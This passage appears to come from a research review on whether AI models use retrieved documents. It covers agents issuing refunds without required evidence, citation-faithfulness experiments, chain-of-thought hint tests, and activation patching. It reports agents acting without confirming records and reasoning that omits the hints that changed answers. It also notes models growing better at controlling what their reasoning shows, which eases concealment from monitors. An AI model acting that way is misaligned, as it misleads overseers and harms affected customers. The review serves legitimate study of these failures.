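The best policy depends on where the documents come from. If they are newer and more authoritative than the model's training data, like a company's current price list, *Don't Pick a Winner* recommends giving them a weight of at least 0.9 out of 1. An old forum post should get less weight.

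An irrelevant passage can even change an answer the model would otherwise have got right. Jeripity Venkata describes work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models abandoned their own answer in more than 60 percent of cases when a passage came before the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. An experimenter who checks only whether the passage changed the answer would count this as use. To find out whether the model used the passage well, the experimenter also has to check that the change followed from the passage's content.

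### Agents that act without a decisive record

When an agent can issue refunds or change records, ignoring a gap in the evidence has direct consequences. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right, and looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't meet this requirement.

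The researchers tested five models, each with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. In the interactive cases that called for a single action, 37 to 67 percent of the agents that acted had not yet gathered all the required evidence. When agents acted after gathering it, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness completed the task correctly at least 93 percent of the time, so most of the problems arose before the action.

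The agents were much better at judging an action than at preparing one. On the same 100 cases, three combinations of model and harness recognised a valid action 95 to 99 percent of the time when they were given it with all the evidence. When they had to find the evidence and take the action themselves, they succeeded 28 to 52 percent of the time.

#### Withholding and contradicting the record

These figures show what evidence an agent had, but not whether the evidence affected its action. Lin and colleagues therefore made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases, leaving the task and tools unchanged. They ran the cases with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its associated harness.

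DeepSeek acted in 41 of 42 matched cases when the record was available and in 22 when it wasn't, a fall of 45 percentage points. The smallest fall among the three agents was 37 points. So the record often affected the decision, but the agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 percent of cases when it was missing.

In 65 of the 66 runs in which an agent acted without the record, it called the affected tool. On average, the agents also called that tool more often than when the record was available, with DeepSeek going from 1.1 calls per case to 2.6. A log of lookups is therefore poor evidence that an action was justified, since a reviewer who checked only that the agent had consulted the right tool would approve all 65 runs. The call counts don't prove that the agents requested the exact record or discovered that it was missing before they acted.

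In 22 of the cases, the researchers changed the record so that it ruled the action out. The rate of action then fell by 55 to 70 percentage points, depending on the agent. This drop was larger than the one from withholding the record, but the two tests did not use all the same cases. When Lin and colleagues compared the two changes on identical cases in a different harness, DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 cases under both, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 under one and 6 of 22 under the other.

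#### Claims, warnings and distractors

Lin and colleagues then kept the record unavailable and varied what else the agent received. In one version, they gave it the relevant tool responses as a package. In another, the requester said somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The table shows how many times each agent acted.

| Condition, with the record unavailable | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
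|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Relevant tool responses supplied as a package | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Requester says the record was checked | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Request marked as urgent | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |

The requester's reassurance had the clearest effect, making the agents act less often. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the reassurance may have drawn attention to the missing record, or looked suspicious when the tools could not confirm it. The explicit warning had no clear effect on any agent, and the package had a clear effect only on Qwen.

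When the decisive record was missing, adding irrelevant records to the package led the agents to make 1.0 to 1.2 more lookups per case but did not make them more careful. All three agents also acted slightly more often, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A longer search therefore doesn't show that an agent will wait for the evidence it needs.

Fewer actions don't always mean better decisions, because an agent can also stop early by giving up or producing an invalid answer. Urgency or warnings might still have small effects that 43 cases are too few to reveal.

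### Agents that skip the report but use its contents

An agent can also leave a document unopened when it has the same information elsewhere. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to answer 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. In one condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the model's input. In another, it saved the report as a file and gave the agent a table of contents, so the agent had to open the sections it wanted.

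With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 never opened the report in 42 to 60 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never opened it in about 10 percent. The GPT agents usually read a second file instead. They had told the simulator to create this file, and it gave the same values with more digits.

In one run, GPT-5.1 had to find the pH of a solution after a reaction. The unopened report gave it as 2.751, which was the correct option. The agent's own file gave 2.75065, but the agent cut off the last two digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750.

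Because the simulator always produces the same result from the same input, the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. GPT-5.2 computed the correct value in 65 percent of runs with the report pasted into its input and in 62.5 percent with the table of contents. But once it had seen the correct value, it answered correctly 95 percent of the time with the pasted report and only 82 percent with the table of contents.

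To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that same point in both conditions. Accuracy was 71.2 percent with the pasted report and 61.8 percent with the table of contents, so the way the agent received the report was enough to lower accuracy by 9.4 percentage points.

In many of these runs, the agent ignored the report but still used the information in it, so an auditor who counted every unopened file as ignored information would overstate the problem. But checking only the final score would miss the problem. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42 percent of runs with no clear change in its overall accuracy, partly because its simulations produced the correct value more often in that condition.

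### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Training

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to refuse to answer when an image was blank or mismatched, cases that ordinary training leaves out. In all 15 runs, across ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell, from 45–88 percent before training to 3–18 percent after. Most of the remaining errors involved the wrong image of the right kind. General training in refusing questions didn't produce this improvement.

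The trained models also sometimes refused to answer when they had the right image. Across four runs with one model, this happened 3.5 to 25 percent of the time. A hospital might accept some unnecessary refusals to avoid reports on X-rays that the model never received, but a model that refused a quarter of valid images would be hard to use.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains models on anonymised text, so they have to rely on the documents they receive. The share of factual questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered without documents fell from 40.3 to 3.8 percent. When the models did have documents, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But a model that knows few facts has little basis for recognising a false document, so this approach suits collections that someone has already checked.

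#### Rules for choosing between answers

A system can also produce one answer with documents and one without, and then choose. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, do this with a score calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer:

score = prior margin + 0.5 × evidence margin

The prior margin is negative if the model, without documents, assigns the retrieved answer a lower probability than its own. The evidence margin compares how much adding the question to the documents raises each answer's probability. This keeps a name from being chosen merely because it appears often in the passages. The system uses the retrieved answer if the score is above −1.5.

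Suppose the prior margin is −2, so the model's own knowledge counts against the retrieved answer. If the evidence margin is 3, the score is −0.5 and the system accepts the retrieved answer. If it is only 0.5, the score is −1.75 and the system keeps the model's own.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored an average of 37.3 out of 100 across two benchmarks without documents and 36.3 with them. Choosing between the two answers by this rule raised the average to 42.6. The rule can't help when both answers are wrong, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on small models.

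*Decoding rules* change how a model picks each word, to make it rely more on the informative passages. One that Xu and colleagues included for comparison raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model with documents from 26.2 to 28.3, but lowered that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 36.3 to 33.9. A developer would need to test such a rule on their own model before relying on it.

#### Checks before an answer or action

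For the PHREEQC agents, the most effective remedy was an instruction that named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent to read it before answering. The rate at which the GPT agents skipped the report fell to below 2 percent. Once they had seen the correct value, they answered correctly about 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 was again as accurate as it had been with the pasted report. Telling the agents to round correctly did not consistently help, even though the visible error was faulty rounding.

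Pasting the report into the input when it fitted, and using the table of contents only for reports that were too long, also raised accuracy, by 4.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 8.0 for GPT-5.1. The developer didn't need to know in advance which file was authoritative.

Software can enforce a check even when an agent would ignore an instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Roh and Han (2026), who found that agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved. A rule that rejected such answers raised accuracy. However, in the cases with a missing record, most agents had called the right tool and would have passed a check that confirmed only that a lookup had taken place.

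A stronger check would examine what the lookup returned. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of a system for analysing heart images, which compared each model's response with the one it gave without the image. The check reduced mirages to zero and preserved the system's diagnostic accuracy. But it depends on the two responses differing, so it could also flag a correct reading when the image shows exactly what the model would have guessed.

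Lin and colleagues' scoring software compares the evidence an agent has obtained with a list of what each action requires. In an audit of 300 actions, human reviewers disagreed with it on 3 of the 150 it had accepted as supported and 2 of the 150 it had rejected. The researchers used it only to grade agents afterwards, but a company could run a similar check before each refund and block the payment if a record was missing. Someone would first have to list the evidence each kind of action requires, then update the list as the company's rules change.

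## Experiments on whether citations and written reasoning reflect what was used

Few readers can rerun a model with altered documents, so they judge what an answer is based on from what the system shows them, usually citations and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Researchers test whether these can be trusted by changing the input and checking whether the citations or reasoning change as they should.

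### The definition of a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the retrieved document it points to supports the statement and causally influenced it. A document can influence a statement without supporting it, for example when a model misreads a report and states something false.

Wallat and colleagues admit that the definition is somewhat abstract and that no single test is likely to settle whether the causal condition is met. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the same definition but examines the causal condition by studying how a model generates citations internally.

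Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources to attach. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because they can't show how the model reached the answer. A model that writes the answer and its citations from the same retrieved documents is more likely to cite faithfully. The researchers therefore tested a model of this kind, Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents.

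### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and gave Command R+ the five best-matching Wikipedia passages for each. The model wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin" for a question about the biggest penguin, and added it to the end of a different document. The name alone isn't evidence that this penguin is the biggest, so it gives the model no good reason to cite that document. They asked the question again with the altered document included and checked whether the model now cited it for the phrase.

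When they planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the reruns in which the new answer repeated the original phrase, which happened 63 to 70 percent of the time.

The paper's summary describes this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure in a stronger form, as the share of post-rationalized citations in "current attributed RAG systems". But the experiment tested one model from 2024, and 57 percent is how often that model cited a document that the researchers had doctored to attract a citation. The figure therefore doesn't show how many citations of ordinary documents are unfaithful.

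### Subtracting what happens without planting

The original experiment also lacked a comparison. Some of the altered documents might have received a citation even without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted the rate without planting:

attributable rate = (citation rate with the words planted) − (citation rate without them)

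They required exactly one citation per sentence. For each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to another passage. They then found the matching sentence in the new answer and checked which passage it cited.

On Natural Questions, the model cited the planted passage for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0%) when that passage was one it had retrieved but not cited. Without planting, it did so for none of the 371, so the rate attributable to planting is 14.0 percentage points.

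The comparison rate of zero follows from the experiment's design. The researchers had selected the passage because the original answer didn't cite it for that sentence. Deleting the four words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable next word, so it repeats that answer. The rate might not be zero in a system with random variation. For the GPT-5.4 search agent described earlier, 15 percent of citation outcomes changed even when the input stayed the same.

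The comparison matters much more for passages the model had already cited for a different sentence. If the researchers count a citation anywhere in the answer, the unplanted rate is 100 percent, because they selected only passages the answer already cited.

| Dataset | Uncited passage: planted | Uncited passage: not planted | Difference (points) | Passage cited elsewhere: planted | Passage cited elsewhere: not planted | Difference (points) |
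|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | +9.1 | 97 of 123 | 123 of 123 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | +14.8 | 50 of 61 | 61 of 61 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | +2.9 | 558 of 623 | 623 of 623 | −10.4 |

On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases (84 percent) with planting and in all 69 without it. The raw rate therefore reflects only how the researchers had selected the passages and is not evidence of post-rationalization. A stricter count includes only cases where the model cited the passage for the sentence the planted words came from. There were 9 such cases out of 69 with planting and none without, a difference of 13.0 percentage points.

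Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the selected phrase, so their 55 percent figure may not have this flaw. Runs without planting would settle the question, but the paper reports none.

Khan and Bhuyan also swapped in passages from unrelated questions. Without planted words, the four models they tested cited these passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Planting the words raised the Qwen model's citation rate by 10.8 points on Natural Questions and by 2.1 points on RAGTruth.

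Their summary that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions fits Natural Questions and HAGRID better than QAMPARI. Across the three datasets, 145 of 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight. The rate is far lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and produces longer answers. A rate measured on one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will cite from another.

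#### Why 57 percent and 14 percent are not comparable

The correction subtracts nothing in this condition, so the gap between the higher and lower figures must come from other differences between the studies.

Command R+ has 104 billion parameters and the Qwen model about 7 billion. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the planted document and keep the original citation, while the Qwen model had to drop one to cite the other. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in documents that the model had judged relevant, whereas Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited.

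The studies also counted different cases. Khan and Bhuyan included every rerun, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They found that even when nothing was planted, the words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers because the model tended to repeat itself, so their reappearance is not evidence that the planting had an effect.

#### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger example, the model had given its answer before the researchers planted the words, so it didn't need the television episode to answer. The article on Ledger was also still in the input. The new citation is therefore poor evidence of where the answer came from.

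The answer may have come from the model's memory, or the model may have read the Ledger article both times and then matched its sentence to the wrong passage. Changing the actor's name in the Ledger article would help show which happened.

A citation that stays where it was isn't necessarily faithful either. A model could answer from memory and then cite the passage whose meaning fits best, and four stray words wouldn't change that choice. The 14 percent figure measures how easily a few copied words can change a citation, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of unfaithful citations.

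Khan and Bhuyan point out a more charitable interpretation. Their prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, and the doctored passage does contain some of the answer's words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. They didn't check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explains them. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so part of the effect may come from where the words appeared.

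#### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train search agents with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to answers a program can confirm as correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, their attributable rates were 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the original Qwen model.

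No agent showed a detectable improvement on any of the four datasets. The only statistically clear change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points above the original model, which is a worse result. This is expected, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage an agent cites.

The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. That is half the original rate of 14 percent on Natural Questions, so a fall to 10 percent could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the searching that the agents had been trained to do. An agent might cite more carefully when it has found the documents itself.

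Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever planted words change a citation. This takes little work, since a program can plant the words and check the result. But an agent could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still cite sources it didn't use, so developers would need a different test to find out whether the training had worked.

### Removing sources to find the ones that mattered

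While planting tests start from the citation, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, start from the answer and look for the parts of the input that led the model to it. They call this *contributive* attribution, as opposed to *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement.

Their software splits the documents into sentences and deletes a random selection, with each sentence having an even chance of staying. It then calculates how probable the model's original answer would be with only the remaining text. After repeating this, it fits a simple formula to the results:

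log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was missing. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and the fitting method pushes the scores of unimportant sentences to zero. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to show that two of the 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

In another example, Llama-3-70B was asked to name an artist who had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson. The highest scores went to the two pieces of text needed for that answer, one about the release of Wilson's album (7.96) and one about the bands he had worked with (5.17).

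The smaller Llama-3-8B correctly said that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, but this time the highest score for any sentence in the article was only 0.04. The model may have already known the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a sentence can score low for this reason even when it supports the statement.

Repetition could produce the same result. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.98 if at least one of two identical sentences is present, and 0.5 otherwise. Deleting one sentence at a time changes nothing, so both appear useless. Trying all four combinations gives each a weight of about 1.9, because one combination removes both. But if ten sentences state the same fact, a random deletion removes all ten once in 1,024 times. With 32 deletions, there is about a 97 percent chance of missing that case, and every sentence would score close to zero.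 An article about a party leader is likely to mention the party many times, so the Askin scores don't show that the model relied on memory.

*The Deterministic Horizon* has the same problem, because its rule is that a citation is valid only if removing the cited paragraph changes the decision. The rule would reject a genuine citation whenever another paragraph contained the same fact. Deleting or altering every passage that states the fact would be a fairer test, although someone would have to find them all.

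The removal test can also miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the first sentence. The test keeps that sentence in place when it removes the document that gave the birth year, so it may not credit the document for the age.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on documents containing hidden instructions known to have changed the model's response. The hidden instruction had the highest score in 85 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of attack, though two of the three sets contained only about 20 cases. A high score is therefore good evidence of influence, but a low score remains ambiguous.

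Each test takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. That is too much for every casual question, but a service could run the test on request for a medical or legal answer, then display the sources that both influenced the answer and support it.

### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Reasoning models* are trained to do this at length. A model generates these steps in the same way as the rest of its output, so they need testing too, even though they can look like a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

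In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What is wrong with the text | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| It justifies an answer that the model had already reached | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to generate it, but the words don't describe the computation | Cut or alter the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
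| It carries hidden information in its exact wording | Paraphrase it, and check whether performance falls |

Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests. They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with filler such as dots, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model didn't need the text. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the answers depended on the reasoning substantially more in some tasks than in others.

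*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that cutting a model's written reasoning shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model that notices the error and recovers may still have needed the steps before the error.

Newer models also differ in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested four models on invented tasks with 100 cases each. One task used film reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Removing part of the reasoning changed the answer in 28 to 35 percent of these cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66 percent on every task, and 100 percent even for reviews with a single obvious cue.

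The study describes reasoning that a model doesn't need as decorative, but some of it may only be redundant. If a model makes the same point in two steps, removing one may change nothing, as with removing one of two identical documents.

The length of a model's written reasoning doesn't show how much of it affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions with and without a cue suggesting an answer. With the cue, the model wrote about as many steps, but far fewer of them affected the answer. In the five cases where the model resisted the cue, about as many steps affected the answer as without it. This suggests that a model that rejects a cue may reason much as it would have without one, though five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

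### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

In a hint test, a researcher repeats a question the model has already answered, adding a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model reported this in its reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) developed the method, biasing models by suggesting an answer or by arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option always came in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations gave other reasons and left out the bias.

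Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in a previous conversation. Others presented it as hidden metadata, as the key used by an automated grader, or as information from unauthorised access.

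These hints changed 10,276 answers. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning had acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size. Models acknowledged the unauthorised information 79.4 percent of the time, but acknowledged the supposed earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time.

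A few answers may have switched by chance, because each model answered the unhinted question only once. The effect was probably small, since models switched to the target answer in 186 of 5,976 runs (3 percent) under the weakest manipulation, which only reordered the options.

#### The result depends on who does the marking

A keyword search of the same reasoning texts, with a panel of three models judging the unclear ones, found acknowledgment in 82.6 percent of cases. This method differed most from Claude Sonnet 4 on the professor hint, where it found acknowledgment in 97.3 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9 percent.

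The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model can mention the professor and then write what looks like an independent argument for the same option. The choice of method also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by keyword search and seventh by Claude's judgments.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate in Chen and colleagues' study. The higher figure is weak evidence that reasoning has become more faithful, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for what counted as acknowledgment, and the model may also have changed.

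People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose one option, and a short answer naturally leaves out most of the reasoning.

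#### Hints in tool results

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent is more likely to encounter misleading information in a search result or a database record. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models with hints about which answer someone would prefer, placed either in the user's message or in a tool's output. In 12 of the models, the reasoning mentioned an indirect hint from the user more often than an explicit hint from a tool.

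Written reasoning may therefore be least informative about what an agent collects for itself. A model that mentions its user's hints could still leave out a retrieved document that changed its decision.

How often a model reports a hint can also depend on whether the hint helps. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It reported harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent. A test that uses only wrong hints could therefore overstate how fully a model reports the information behind its correct answers.

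#### What developers report about current models

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. None of the companies had reported tests covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and their methods differed too much to compare directly.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. It also described the model as substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning. Anthropic's audits continued to find unfaithful reasoning in Claude models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as readable and informative, but harder to monitor than that of past models. The company doesn't routinely publish faithfulness tests in its safety reports.

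GPT-6 Astra was also much better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its reasoning. This ability makes deliberate concealment easier, though it doesn't prove that a model hides anything. Google DeepMind found no such increase for Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for reasoning length.

### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large model. The steps the reasoning does describe could still have contributed to the answer.

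In hint tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. Replacing those texts with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one setting, so the texts had influenced answers even though they left out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated a hint's *direct effect* on the answer from its *indirect effect*, which passes through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.10. If the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept, and the probability rises to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If the question stays the same but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint, and the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. For the professor hint, they found an indirect effect in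 all three small models on every task, even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning can affect the answer, but the reasoning may still not tell a reader what the answer was based on. For example, a professor's opinion can lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and that argument can then lead the model to choose B. The reader sees the argument but doesn't learn that the professor's opinion shaped it.

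Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning texts for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When Gemma 3 4B made 16 attempts with the professor hint, at least one mentioned it close to 90 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete, since more attempts wouldn't help a model that could never report the hint. The small models barely improved when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

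But most readers see only one text. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of mentioning the hint, a 90 percent chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would mean that 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9, so p would be about 13 percent. Someone reading a single text would see no mention of the hint about 87 percent of the time.

The program that judged whether the texts mentioned the hint was also unreliable, finding only 31 percent of the mentions that people had identified. The researchers therefore repeated the replacement test using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

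Incomplete reasoning is most useful for what it includes. If an agent writes that it is about to issue a refund without checking the charge, a monitor can stop the refund, even if other agents skip the check without mentioning it. When the reasoning doesn't mention a document, that is much weaker evidence of whether the model used it, because a model can use or ignore a document without mentioning it.

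A monitor also has to understand the reasoning it reads. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that a panel of language models could fail to judge reasoning on difficult security tasks even when it had the reference answer. Experts or better software might have succeeded. Developers therefore need to test both whether the reasoning is faithful and whether their own monitor can judge it on the kind of task it will oversee.

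## Measurements inside language models

A model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer, and removing a document may not change the answer if the model can also recall the fact from training. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can instead examine its calculations as it writes. The model can copy an answer from a document or recall the same answer from training, but it should use partly different calculations in each case.

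A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's *activation*. Every layer updates this list in two steps. First, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, such as a name in a retrieved document. Then a *feed-forward layer* works on each token separately and adds much of what the model learned in training. The model uses the final activation to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that several of these studies use, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each.

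Attention heads should carry the word "Berlin" to the answer when a model takes it from a document, and feed-forward layers should supply it when the model answers from memory. In practice the two routes mix, which is the main difficulty for every method that tries to separate them.

### Patching activations from another run

*Activation patching* tests whether an activation carries the information a model uses to produce an answer. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a linguist will see a student in one prompt, and the model has to complete the sentence "the student will be seen by the". A second prompt is identical except that an actor replaces the linguist.

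The experimenter runs the model on the linguist prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the actor prompt, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. If the model now writes "linguist", that activation carried the information that determined the answer. Repeating this for other tokens and layers shows that the information starts at the subject's name in the early layers and reaches the last token of the prompt in the later ones.

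Patches often have only a partial effect, which *Test, then Route* (2026) measures like this:

share recovered = (preference after the patch − preference before) / (preference in the saved run − preference before)

Suppose the model's score for "linguist" minus its score for "actor" is −4 in the actor run and 4 in the linguist run. A patch that raises this difference from −4 to 2 recovers 6 of the 8 points, or 75 percent.

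*How Do LLMs Cite?* applied patching to citations. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They measured whether the model was more likely to continue its answer with the opening bracket of a citation or with a full stop.

A question about the capital of Uganda was worded identically in both runs, but swapping the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. That activation apparently encoded whether the same name had appeared in the document. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important. The researchers conclude that a name-matching process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether the model gives a citation.

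This would explain why planted words can attract a citation. However, the study traced only the citation marker, not how the model produced the answer. A model could copy "Kampala" from the document and still cite it because the names match. The citation would then identify the correct source, but for a poor reason.

The researchers also adjusted the parts of the model they had identified. Strengthening some by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, and weakening others by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that needed several documents, the same strengthening raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

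#### Does patching just break the model?

A patched model combines activations from two runs, which might put it in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so a changed answer could be a sign of damage. *Test, then Route* guards against this by counting a change only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30 percent of the probability. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) compares each patch with a random change of the same size and with a patch that replaces an activation with itself.

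*Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives the best reply to this objection. It studied models with 27 and 32 billion parameters as they wrote rhyming couplets. When the researchers patched in the activation of a different rhyme word, the models rhymed with that word up to 96 and 90 percent of the time. Control patches almost never had this effect. A damaged model would be unlikely to find the right rhyme so reliably. However, both peak figures come from a single pair of words.

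Patching also needs two closely matched prompts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) explains that a poor match can make the activations unstable. A matching sentence about an actor is easy to write, but a matching version of five long web pages is much harder.

### Scoring context against stored knowledge

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both routes at once. They studied *hallucinations*, here meaning statements that accurate retrieved documents contradict or don't support.

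Their context score starts with the tenth of the document's tokens that an attention head weights most heavily. It compares the average activation of those tokens with that of the token the model is writing. A high score means that what the head attended to resembles what the model wrote. Their knowledge score converts the activations before and after a feed-forward layer into next-word probabilities and measures how much the layer changed them. The two are combined as follows:

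hallucination score = α × (knowledge scores of selected feed-forward layers) − β × (context scores of selected attention heads)

The weights α and β are positive, so a response scores high when the feed-forward layers change a lot and the writing is not very similar to the documents. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones.

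Researchers usually report the accuracy of such detectors as an *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On the RAGTruth dataset, the better version of ReDeEP reached 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.73 for the best other method. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 0.82 and 0.81.

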